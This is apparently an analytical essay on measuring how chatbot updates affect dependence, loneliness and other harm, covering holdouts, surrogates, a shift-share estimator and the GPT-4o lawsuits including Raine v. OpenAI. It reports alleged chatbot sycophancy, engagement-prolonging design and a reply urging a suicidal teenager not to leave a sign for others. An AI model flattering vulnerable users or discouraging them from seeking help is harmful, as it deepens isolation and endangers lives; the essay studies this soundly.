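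Suppose that 20% of past users who preferred confiding in a chatbot to confiding in friends at week 4 were dependent on it by week 26, compared with 5% of other users. In a four-week experiment, 30% of people on the new version have this preference, compared with 20% on the old one. The predicted rate of dependence is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5% for the new version and 8% for the old one, an estimated effect of 1.5 percentage points.

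For this to be correct, the whole effect of the update on dependence has to pass through the early measurement. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, write a version of this condition as

Y ⊥ W | S, X

where W is the version a person was assigned, X is what the analyst knew about them beforehand, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Among people with the same S and X, knowing which version they had would tell us nothing more about their later outcome.

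The past relationship between S and Y must also be causal. If lonely people prefer confiding in chatbots and would become dependent anyway, an update that changes the preference may not change dependence. The relationship must also hold for the new version. One workshop participant warned about teams that see that people active after 7 days are often still active after 60, then send everyone a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day activity without necessarily creating the habit it used to indicate.

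### When the update keeps acting

A permanent update breaks the first condition because it goes on affecting people after the early measurement. Two causal paths lead to the late outcome:

- update in weeks 1 to 4 → preference at week 4 → dependence at week 26
- update in weeks 5 to 26 → dependence at week 26

The second path bypasses week 4, so no measurement taken then can capture it. In the example, the 20% and 5% risks come from people who stayed on the old version throughout, so the 9.5% prediction applies to people who use the new version for four weeks and then switch back. If they stay on the new version, the risks might rise to 28% and 8%. The true rate of dependence would then be 0.3 × 28% + 0.7 × 8% = 14%, and the effect would be 6 percentage points instead of 1.5.

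A person's outcome is Y(1,0) if they have the update only until week 4, Y(1,1) if they keep it, and Y(0,0) if they never get it. The surrogate method estimates the average of Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), but a developer launching a permanent update needs to know the average of Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose learning during the experiment how one period's measurements lead to the next period's under each version, then repeating those steps to project both groups into the future. In two experiments on WeChat, the Chinese social network, each with over a million users, this reduced the error in estimating later effects by 59.8% on average, compared with simpler forecasts. But an analyst can't learn about a process that begins in week ten from a four-week experiment.

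For a company that tracks activity, the simplest surrogate for the long-term effect on activity is the early effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that more elaborate surrogates often struggle to beat it, but it would have given the wrong sign for Facebook's holdout. Surrogates also tend to produce narrow confidence intervals, which don't account for the possibility that their assumptions are false. The only way to check a surrogate is to run at least a few long experiments and compare its predictions with the results.

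### The wrong sign at Pandora

The Pandora experiment also shows how estimates of long-run effects can go wrong without random assignment. Advertisers target particular listeners, such as men of a certain age in one city, so the people who hear the most ads differ from other listeners.

Goli and colleagues compared the experimental results with several standard methods that ignored the random assignment, including following the same listeners over time and controlling for detailed characteristics. In the experiment, more ads led more people to pay for the ad-free service, but the observational methods estimated that more ads reduced subscriptions. These methods also greatly exaggerated how much ads reduced listening.

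Pandora had data on millions of people, so a larger sample would not have helped. A study comparing users who received many clingy replies with users who received few could go wrong in the same way, because the replies depend partly on what users write.

### More use is not better health

The platform experiments measured activity. Lower activity after two years was bad for Facebook, but not necessarily for its users. With chatbots, higher use could itself be a sign of harm. Suppose an update raises daily use by 3% after a month and by 10% after two years because people are becoming dependent. The effect never changes direction, so a company that looks only at use would consider the update a growing success.

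Researchers running a chatbot holdout would therefore need to survey large numbers of people. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that changes to ranking seldom affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. Researchers would need about 2,200 responses from each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the college study, 0.085 standard deviations. They would need about 39,000 from each group to detect an effect of 0.02 with the same probability. They should also survey people who have stopped using the chatbot.

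One holdout is not enough to identify which update caused a harm. If the developer releases updates in March and June, it needs a group that receives the first but not the second. The percentages here are invented:

| Group | Updates received | Dependent in December |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 4.0% |
| B | March | 5.5% |
| C | March and June | 5.7% |

The March update caused 1.5 points of the rise, and adding the June update caused another 0.2. With only groups A and C, the developer would know that the two updates together caused 1.7 points, but not how much each contributed. Each further update requires one more group, and testing every combination would require far more groups. This design doesn't show what the June update would have done without the March one.

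### Keeping people on an old model

Sigerson and colleagues list engineering work and withholding a better product from some users among the drawbacks of long experiments. A chatbot developer would also have to keep old models running and maintain their filters, memory and other features. If it improves these for the holdout group too, that group no longer has quite the old version, but if it doesn't, the comparison includes every difference that has built up since.

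A holdout is easiest to justify ethically when nobody knows which version is better for people. Releasing an update to everyone is also an experiment on users, but without a comparison group, and if the update turns out to be harmful, a holdout would have spared some of them. A holdout is not justified when the old version has a known danger. After the replay tests of GPT-4o, for example, a developer could not reasonably leave randomly chosen people on it for a year to see how they fared. Urgent safety fixes should go to both groups, even though developers then can't use the holdout to measure their effects.

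Companies already accept some risk to users for the sake of measurement. Meta says on its page about *integrity holdouts* that it exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure how well its efforts work. Facebook's two-year holdout selected users instead of content. In either case, the people who see worse material may not know they are part of a test.

Asking for consent would be fairer, and a developer could still randomise among the users who agree. As in the abstention trial, though, the most dependent users might refuse to take part. The developer should also decide in advance what level of harm would stop the experiment, and have someone outside the product team check the results.

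Ending a holdout can itself hurt people. Someone who has confided in the same version for a year may experience the switch as a loss, as Replika's users did in 2023. Researchers should give the final questionnaire before the switch, because answers given afterwards would mix the effects of the old version with distress at losing it.

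## Google's estimator for updates that reach everyone at once

A holdout needs some users to stay on the old version, but developers often release an update to everyone at once. That leaves no unexposed group, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the update's effects from those of publicity and the season.

*Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026), a paper from Google, compares updated users with one another. An update rarely changes every task equally. If it makes a model much better at coding but only slightly better at fiction, programmers get more of the improvement than novelists do, even though both groups use the same version over the same period. Tribbia studied whether better replies lead people to use a product more. The same approach could help show whether worse behaviour leads to harm.

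### Exposure by task

The analyst sorts each user's conversations from before the update into tasks, such as coding, and scores each version of the model on each task. User i's exposure in week t is then

Q_it = Σ w_ic · q_c,v(t)

where w_ic is the share of the user's earlier conversations that belonged to task c, and q_c,v(t) is the score on that task of the version running in week t. The sum runs over all tasks.

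Next, the analyst subtracts the average exposure of everyone on the same version. This step, called centring, leaves only the differences between users. In simplified form, the regression is

log-odds of being active = β · (centred exposure) + version effect + week effect + user effect + controls

Log-odds express a probability in a form that suits regression. The version effect absorbs anything that changed for all users when the version came out, including publicity. The controls are subscription type and the person's initial level of activity. The coefficient β measures how much more active people are when their usual tasks get better replies. Tribbia's main model also allows this relationship to curve.

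Economists call this a shift-share design because it combines a shift that reaches everyone (the update) with shares that differ between people (their mix of tasks). It assumes that, given the controls, a person's mix of tasks is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome.

### Why the shares come from before the update

An analyst could instead recalculate each user's shares every week, but people change what they ask for in response to the model. If coding improves, they may code more, so their exposure would partly result from the update. Reverse causation is also a risk, because people who become lonelier may ask for more personal advice, which would raise their weekly exposure.

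*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of how much these reactions can matter. People ask one of two models for a routine email, and those who get an excellent draft return with a harder request. The new model does as well as the old one on routine emails and much better on hard ones. Yet its overall success rate is lower, at 81% against 87%, because its excellent drafts lead people to make more hard requests. Fixed shares avoid this problem by comparing the versions on the same mix of tasks.

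However, fixed shares go out of date. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, suggests that a new model may prompt people to explore again. Fixed shares therefore measure the exposure people would have had with their old habits.

### A test on simulated users

Tribbia tested the method on simulated data with known effects. The data covered 100,000 users over 26 weeks, with new versions in weeks 8 and 16. The shares came from the first seven weeks, and the main model used a sample of 2,000 users.

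For the number of days people were active each week, the estimates recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect, depending on how Tribbia fitted the model. Recovery was 62% with weekly shares and 63% without version effects. Estimating the shares from only three weeks of earlier use reduced recovery from 87% to 78%.

Tribbia attributes the shortfall mainly to noise in the shares. Someone who normally spends half their time on coding might spend 60% on it in one seven-week period, and such errors tend to pull the estimate towards zero. The proposed correction divides the estimate by the correlation between people's earlier and later shares, which averaged 0.861. This raised the estimate from 0.876 to 1.017, close to the true value of 1. The correction worked less well for other outcomes, as the next table shows. The table's first row starts from a slightly different estimate.

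| Outcome | True effect | Raw estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Quitting the product | −0.60 | −0.82 | −0.95 |
| Session length | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The raw estimate for session length was already right, so the correction made it too large, and the new confidence interval (0.43 to 0.49) excluded the true value. Tribbia attributes this to the linear model used for session length, which this kind of noise doesn't bias. An analyst with real data wouldn't know the true effect and couldn't tell which estimate was closer, so reporting both, as Tribbia recommends, is sensible.

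One of two further checks for false effects was to shuffle exposure at random among users. The effect disappeared, as it should. But shuffling also breaks any link between users' tasks and their other characteristics, so this check can't detect confounding.

The other check used the next version's scores to predict current activity. As in the test that Flanders and colleagues devised for air pollution, future exposure should have no effect on the present, but here it appeared to have one (p < 0.001). The simulated model improved at every task with each version, so current and future exposure had a correlation of 0.97 and the regression could hardly separate their effects. Tribbia expects the check to be more useful with real updates that improve some tasks and worsen others.

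The simulation shows that the method can work when its main assumption is true. Tribbia acknowledges that the assumption would fail if, for example, software engineers' activity was already growing at a different rate from creative writers', but reports no simulation of that case.

### Adapting the method to harm

An analyst could study harm by replacing quality with sycophancy and activity with a loneliness score. Tribbia's paper does not include this adaptation, and all the numbers in the adaptation are invented.

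Suppose 10% of the old version's replies are sycophantic, whatever the task. After an update, the rate is 0.12 in coding and 0.50 in personal advice. Half of the users spend 80% of their time on coding and 20% on advice, and the other half do the reverse. Their exposures after the update are

mostly coding: 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.196

mostly advice: 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.424

Suppose each extra 10 percentage points of sycophantic replies raises loneliness by 2.5 points over six months. During those months, winter also adds 3 points for everyone, and a new memory feature in the update adds 4.

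| | Mostly coding | Mostly advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in exposure | 0.096 | 0.324 | 0.228 |
| Loneliness from sycophancy | 2.4 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Loneliness from winter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Loneliness from the memory feature | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total rise in loneliness | 9.4 | 15.1 | 5.7 |

The analyst sees only the exposures and the total rises. Dividing 5.7 by 0.228 gives 25 points of loneliness per unit of exposure, or 2.5 points per 10 percentage points, which is correct. Winter doesn't distort the estimate because it affects both groups equally.

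The example uses the change in each person's exposure and loneliness, while Tribbia's main model uses levels. A model may be better at some tasks than others even before an update, so comparing levels partly captures lasting differences between people who do different tasks. For example, people who seek personal advice may have been lonelier all along. In the simulation, two simpler models based on each user's own changes recovered only 78% and 69% of the true effect. Tribbia attributes the shortfall to fitting straight lines to an outcome that can't go below zero or above seven days. A loneliness scale also has limits, but this is less of a problem if few people score near either end.

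### Harm that reaches everyone

In the example, the memory feature raised every user's loneliness by 4 points. The method can't detect this because the version effect combines those 4 points with the 3 from winter, and nothing in the data shows how to divide the total of 7.

Sycophancy itself could go undetected in the same way. If the update had raised it from 0.10 to 0.40 in every task, everyone's loneliness would have risen by 7.5 points, and the analyst would have had no difference between the groups from which to estimate the effect. Finding no difference between users is therefore weak evidence that an update was safe.

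Even when sycophancy rises unevenly, calculating the total harm requires assuming that harm is proportional to exposure. In the example, average exposure rose by 0.21, which at 25 points per unit gives an average harm of 5.25 points. If a little flattery is harmless and a lot is not, the total will be wrong even when the comparison between groups is right.

### When advice-seekers were already changing

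Now suppose the update is harmless, but loneliness was already rising by 5.7 points more every six months among people who mostly seek advice than among the coders. The analyst would again divide 5.7 by 0.228, get 25, and blame sycophancy for a trend that began before the update.

This is a realistic danger, because *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that feeling less connected predicted more social chatbot use later. People who already use a chatbot mainly for advice may therefore be partway through a decline in connection. As in the Replika comparison, the bias could also go the other way if people seek advice when they are loneliest and then recover.

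Surveying people twice before the update would let the analyst check whether advice-seekers were already getting lonelier faster than others. A later update that reduces sycophancy in personal advice would be a stronger test. If sycophancy was responsible, the people whose loneliness had grown most should become less lonely, or at least stop getting lonelier, after a suitable lag, whereas an existing trend would probably continue.

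Publicity can also affect the groups differently. News that a company is withdrawing a popular model will upset people who confide in it more than people who use it to fix code. The version effect removes only the part of this reaction that both groups share.

Fixed shares cause another problem if the update changes what people talk about. Suppose the new version is so agreeable that the coders begin confiding in it and switch to 80% personal advice, the task where it is most sycophantic. Their true exposure is now 0.424, but the analyst still records 0.196. If they all switched immediately, sycophancy would raise loneliness by 8.1 points in both groups, and the estimated effect would be zero. Vecchione and colleagues' interviews suggest that such drift is common but usually gradual.

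The samples would also have to be large. Suppose that raising exposure from 0 to 1 had an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, like the fall in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. A difference of 0.228 in exposure would then produce an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably would take about 7,500 people in each group, all with wellbeing scores from before and after the update.

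Tribbia says the next step is to use the estimator in the real world, and no published study appears to have applied it to wellbeing. The estimator seems most useful for finding updates worth testing in a randomised trial, since a developer could run it on records of past releases.

### Users who upgrade at different times

Some products let people decide when to upgrade, so old and new versions run side by side. *Causal Inference in Repeated Observational Studies* (von Brzeski, Taddy and Draper, 2015) examined such a product at eBay, following 10.5 million users for 52 weeks while the company released seven versions. The study estimated how each release affected users' activity, which it treated as a sign of satisfaction.

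Early adopters were more active than people who waited, which makes a release's effect hard to estimate. A simple comparison of upgraders' activity in the six weeks before and after each release implied that activity would have been 18% lower without version 9 and 28% lower without version 10. When the analysis adjusted for early adoption but covered only version 9, its estimates ranged from 12% lower activity without the release to 35% higher, depending on the weeks included. With only one release, being an early adopter and having the new version are almost the same thing, so a regression can't separate their effects.

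But different people upgrade early each time, so by modelling all the releases together, von Brzeski and colleagues could estimate how active early adopters usually were and adjust for it. The apparent benefits then disappeared. They estimated that activity would have been about the same without version 9 and 2.8% higher without version 10.

These estimates are more believable, but the researchers judged them partly on that basis. eBay's experts doubted that any release had a large effect, and the researchers used this doubt as an informal guide to which results were reasonable. A developer who expects an update to be harmless could dismiss real evidence of harm in the same way. A randomised comparison is a better check, and Young and Dillon (2026) have released Microsoft data that allows one. The data covers both a randomised rollout of a feature and users who chose to turn it on.

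The eBay method estimates a version's effect only until the next version arrives, a period of seven weeks for version 9. It also requires users who can stay on an old version, which is often impossible when a chatbot runs on the company's servers.

Users of a company's other models may still serve as a comparison group. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a US export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

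More than 90% of these developers' changes were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out, usually by the developers themselves, so a better model could not have raised the figure much. A study of dependence could have a similar problem if its questionnaire detects only severe cases. Distress at losing a companion model could also hide any benefit from a 19-day break.

### Bounds from an earlier trial

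If a developer has run a randomised trial of older versions, it may be able to estimate a range for the effect of a new one without another trial. Chen and Oberst (2025) show how in *Just Trial Once*, for medical software that alerts doctors to patients at risk. The trial shows roughly what would happen to patients for whom the new model gives the same output as a model in the trial, but it doesn't narrow the possible outcomes for other patients.

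In the simplest case, let s be the share of people for whom the new model does something untested, and r the average outcome among everyone else. The overall average then lies between

(1 − s)·r + s·Y_min and (1 − s)·r + s·Y_max

where Y_min and Y_max are the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Suppose 10% of users became dependent on the old version in a trial. A new version treats 90% of users in the same way, and 10% of them would become dependent. For the remaining 10% of users, the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Overall dependence would be between 9% and 19%, so the update could reduce it by 1 percentage point or increase it by 9.

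These bounds would be much wider over months of conversation. If a new version behaved as the old one did in 99% of daily conversations, and the differences fell at random, only about 16% of users would see no new behaviour in 180 days. Dependence could then be anywhere from about 2% to 86%. To get a useful answer, the analyst would have to assume that small differences between conversations don't matter.

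Chen and Oberst also assume that, when two models give the same output, the better-performing one never leads to a worse outcome. This is plausible for medical alerts, since doctors may ignore a system that often raises false alarms. It could be false for a chatbot, because flattery may do more harm when it comes from a model the user has learned to trust. A trial of several models can test the assumption by comparing people who received the same output from models of different quality. Including models that behave differently also leaves fewer untested outputs, which narrows the bounds for later versions.

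## Lawsuits over GPT-4o: attributing one person's harm to a design choice

A study can show that an update harmed some users without identifying any of them, but a court has to decide whether a company's choices harmed a particular person. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in San Francisco, is one of the most detailed attempts to show this for a chatbot.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He came to confide in it about his suicidal thoughts, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the *First Amended Complaint*, in which the parents blame the design of GPT-4o and two changes that OpenAI made to its rules on specific dates. The parents would have to prove these allegations at trial.

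### The changes the family blames

OpenAI writes down how it wants its models to behave, and since May 2024 it has done so in a document called the Model Spec. The family describes three stages:

- From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".
- On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced this rule. ChatGPT was now supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not to "change or quit the conversation".
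- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm out of its list of "disallowed content" and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The rules still said that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm.

The family also blames GPT-4o's memory, humanlike language, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations. They allege that OpenAI chose these features to increase engagement, and that the features made Adam dependent and drew him away from his family.

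Each accusation implies a different counterfactual, and Adam's own history can help with only one of them.

| Change blamed | Counterfactual | When Adam used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 rules | ChatGPT keeps the refusal rule | only after the change |
| GPT-4o's design | a plainer assistant without these features | only after the change |
| February 2025 rules | the May 2024 rules stay in force | before and after the change |

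Adam started using ChatGPT regularly four months after OpenAI removed its refusal rule, so his chats include no period before that change. The complaint gives two conflicting dates for the removal, May 2024 in one paragraph and February 2025 in another.

The scope of the old rule is also unclear. The 2022 guidelines applied to content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The family takes this to mean that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the guidelines might not have applied to a teenager who wrote that life felt meaningless.

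The February 2025 change to the Model Spec may not have altered ChatGPT's behaviour on the day it was published, because a new Model Spec takes effect only when OpenAI trains or instructs a model to follow it. The family argues that replies from April 2025 fit the February rules because they acknowledge Adam's feelings, reassure him and keep him talking. But ChatGPT was already supposed to make users feel heard and stay in the conversation under the May 2024 rules, so the same replies could have followed from those. Comparing model snapshots from January and March 2025 would be a better test of whether the February change affected ChatGPT's behaviour.

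The family also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update that it began to release on 24 April 2025, 13 days after Adam died, so that update can't have affected him. GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the update, though.

According to the family's complaint, OpenAI's published figures show that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. These figures support the claim that the product was unsafe in the way Adam used it, but they don't show that either rule change made it less safe.

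TIME (2025) reports that the amended complaint changes the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Proving intent would not prove causation, because a company can weaken a safeguard for bad reasons without changing what happens to a particular user. A change made in good faith can also cause fatal harm.

### Did his use jump in February?

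The family's main evidence about timing is Adam's dated chat record. *News Alert* (2025), a one-page summary of the amended complaint, gives these figures:

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share containing self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | a few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

The complaint adds that Adam's daily time on ChatGPT rose from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for risk, flagged two or three of his messages a week in December and more than 20 a week by April.

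The increase is large, but these figures can't show that it began in February. If the number of flagged messages had grown by a steady 68% a month from December, it would have gone from 2.5 a week to 4.2, 7.1, 11.9 and then 20 in April. A sudden acceleration after 12 February could produce the same first and last values. Weekly counts, analysed as an interrupted time series, would help to distinguish the two patterns. Even a clear jump could reflect reverse causation, with worsening distress leading to more use.

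The counts also measure different things. Seventeen per cent of 300 chats is about 51 a day, far more than the 20 or so messages flagged each week, and Adam himself mentioned suicide 213 times in the whole record. The "self-harm language" figure may include ChatGPT's replies or use a broader list of words. The 300 may also be a peak, because the complaint describes it in one place as a daily rate and in another as the number of messages he sent in a single day. An expert analysing the log would need to establish what each figure counts before inferring a trend.

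### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company made arguments about his earlier risk, other influences on him and its terms of use.

Adam had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began when he was 11, years before he used it. The family's complaint quotes the same message. OpenAI also said that he had described asking people close to him for help and being ignored, and that he had said a higher dose of his medication made him suicidal. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.

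If these facts are right, neither rule change can have caused Adam's first suicidal thoughts. But either change could still have made his existing thoughts worse, or led to a death that would otherwise not have happened. A person with a history of suicidal thoughts might also be more easily harmed by a bad reply.

The 100 referrals are inconclusive because the content of the other replies also matters. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That count is also inconclusive on its own, since it would include any reply urging him to call a suicide hotline.

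The terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, and OpenAI argues that Adam's misuse caused or contributed to the harm "in whole or in part". This argument is mostly about who should be held responsible. If misuse was only part of the cause, ChatGPT could have been another part. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

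OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. The family later chose to keep only a portion sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision. For now, outsiders mostly have excerpts and counts that one side or the other selected.

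### Where the cases stand

As of mid-October 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death. OpenAI announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that a court had coordinated multiple mental health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, but it did not name the cases.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 10 October 2026 that people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a summary by Digital Trends. The newspaper linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Digital Trends cautions that these links don't establish that the chatbot caused each event.

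The total number of suits against OpenAI is much higher. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reported 30 new ones in a single day in September. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes more suits, filed by eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs in the week after the Journal's report.

One ruling has discussed causation, without deciding it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue alongside the state one. He reasoned that whether the model caused Adams's death was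 not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The ruling shows that one set of conversations can raise separate causal questions, because encouraging paranoia about a relative and encouraging self-harm are different behaviours.

Settlements are even less informative. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports that Character.AI and Google settled two suits over teenagers' deaths without disclosing the terms or admitting liability.

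The closest thing to a finding on causation comes from a social media lawsuit. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed Instagram and YouTube for her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) explains that her case was about features such as infinite scroll rather than other users' posts. Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict suggests that a jury can attribute one person's slow decline to a product's design, but it does not establish how likely a chatbot is to cause such a decline.

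### Can it cause this harm, and did it?

When a product may have caused an illness, American courts often consider separately whether this kind of product can cause this kind of harm in anyone (*general causation*) and whether it did so in this person (*specific causation*). For example, a chemical may be able to cause a cancer that a particular worker would have developed without being exposed to it.

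Both questions depend on the *but-for test*, under which the defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. General causation requires only that some people would have escaped the harm, while specific causation requires that the plaintiff be one of them. Establishing specific causation therefore means comparing Y(1) with Y(0) for a single person, although nobody can observe both.

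The choice of counterfactual matters as much in a lawsuit as in a study. Soelberg's estate alleges that the deaths would not have occurred but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT, so its counterfactual is a life without that relationship. Proving this wouldn't show that an earlier version of ChatGPT would have been safer. A plaintiff may not have to blame an update, because a product can be defective compared with a safer design that the company never released. The Raines argue, for example, that OpenAI could have ended conversations about self-harm automatically, as they say it did with requests for copyrighted text. They also say that a proper warning would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT.

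The Raines allege that each of these failures was a "substantial factor" in Adam's death, which is the usual test for causation in California. A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. In most cases, conduct fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it (the "but-for" test). The main exception is when two causes were each enough to produce the harm alone. The but-for test would then rule out both, just as leaving out one training change at a time rules out both changes when either is enough to make a model sycophantic.

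### The probability of causation

If researchers had measured how much an update raises the risk of a harm, a court could use that figure to estimate the chance that the update caused one person's case. The *risk ratio*, RR, is the risk on the new version divided by the risk on the old one. The *probability of causation* is then

PC = (RR − 1) / RR

The formula comes from counting cases. In this invented example, 100,000 people use each version for a year, and some become dependent.

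| | RR = 1.5 | RR = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on the old version | 20 | 20 |
| Cases on the new version | 30 | 40 |
| Extra cases | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of causation | 10/30 = 33% | 20/40 = 50% |

When the risk ratio is 1.5, a third of the people who became dependent on the new version did so because of the update. If nothing else distinguishes them, there is a 33% chance that the update caused any one person's dependence. Civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so some American courts have looked for a risk ratio above 2.

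This works only if the risk ratio is free of confounding and the people in the study resemble the plaintiff in age, vulnerability and amount of use. An average over adults who ask for recipes would be of little use for estimating the risk to a teenager who spent four hours a day confiding in a chatbot.

The formula also assumes that the update didn't protect anyone. Suppose it prevented 5 of the original 20 cases and caused 15 new ones. The total is still 30 and the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the update caused half of the cases rather than a third. This could easily happen with a chatbot, because a warmer reply may comfort one person and deepen another's isolation.

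In the late 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out that the formula counts only extra cases, so it misses people who would have been harmed eventually but were harmed sooner because of the exposure. In the first example, 20 of the 30 people on the new version would have become dependent within the year anyway. If the update made 10 of those 20 dependent six months earlier, it harmed 20 of the 30, or 67%. The formula still gives 33%, because the number of cases at the end of the year is the same. More frequent counts wouldn't fully solve this, since different mixtures of new and hastened cases can produce the same totals.

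The objection is especially important for deaths because everyone dies eventually, so causing a death always means hastening it. The true probability is higher than the formula suggests when an update prevents some cases or hastens others. If the risk ratio is accurate for people like the plaintiff, the formula therefore gives a minimum, and a ratio below 2 does not show that a claim is probably false.

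The formula also helps evaluate OpenAI's argument about prior risk. Suppose an update adds 10 cases a year per 100,000 people. For people whose risk was already 10 per 100,000, the risk doubles and the probability of causation is 50%. For people whose risk was 90 per 100,000, the risk rises only to 100 and the probability is 10%. But if the update doubles everyone's risk, the probability is 50% for both groups. A history of suicidal thoughts therefore weakens the case for causation only if the update's effect doesn't grow with a person's existing risk, and nobody knows whether it does.

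Nobody appears to have published a reliable risk ratio for any chatbot update. One can't be calculated from the reported deaths alone because they have no comparison group. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average, about 1,700 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide every week even if the product had no effect on anyone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a study would need to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year. Researchers could measure dependence or delusions with far fewer people, but a risk ratio for dependence can't simply be applied to a suicide.

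### What a chat log can prove

Without a risk ratio, the lawsuits rely heavily on chat logs. A complete log is strong evidence of the order of events. In Adam's case, it shows he was discussing suicide in late 2024, so the February change could not have been the origin of those thoughts.

A log also preserves ChatGPT's exact replies. The Raines allege that Adam once wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions for someone to find, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave one. A reply like that is much stronger evidence than a keyword count, because it points to a specific way the conversation may have kept others from helping him. Its weight still depends on the surrounding messages, so a fair analysis would have people label every reply in the log without knowing when the rules changed, instead of relying on excerpts chosen by either side.

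If the company recorded which version wrote each reply, the log can show what the person was exposed to, which is more useful when someone used several versions. Fortune (2025) reports that six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven suits in November 2025 over suicides and delusions. According to the Center for Humane Technology, several of the seven had used ChatGPT before GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's replies became more emotional and sycophantic in May 2024. Unlike Adam's record, their logs could show how the same person's conversations changed when GPT-4o arrived. A change in the replies would be fairly easy to verify, but a change in the person's mental health would be harder to interpret because the comparison includes only people who were harmed.

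Logs that reach researchers have the same selection problem. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that has collected almost 450 volunteered accounts of delusional spirals. These accounts can show how a spiral unfolds but not how often ordinary use leads to one. To estimate that rate, researchers would also need logs from people who were not harmed.

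Mills Rodrigo also describes analyses of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, which suggest that the user and the chatbot both reinforce a delusion. This makes it harder to work out what would have happened with another version of the chatbot.

A log also leaves out most of what happens away from the screen. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old whose family did not sue. Her log runs to nearly 1,800 pages and includes suicidal thoughts she had hidden from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. It shows that ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but not whether she called it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot Sophie would have confided more in other people and might still be alive. This but-for claim may be right, but the log can't confirm it.

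The same gap exists in Adam's case. If ChatGPT had refused to discuss suicide, he might have told someone in his family, but he might also have turned to another website or told no one. Replaying his messages through an older snapshot would show how that version might have replied, but not what he would have done next.

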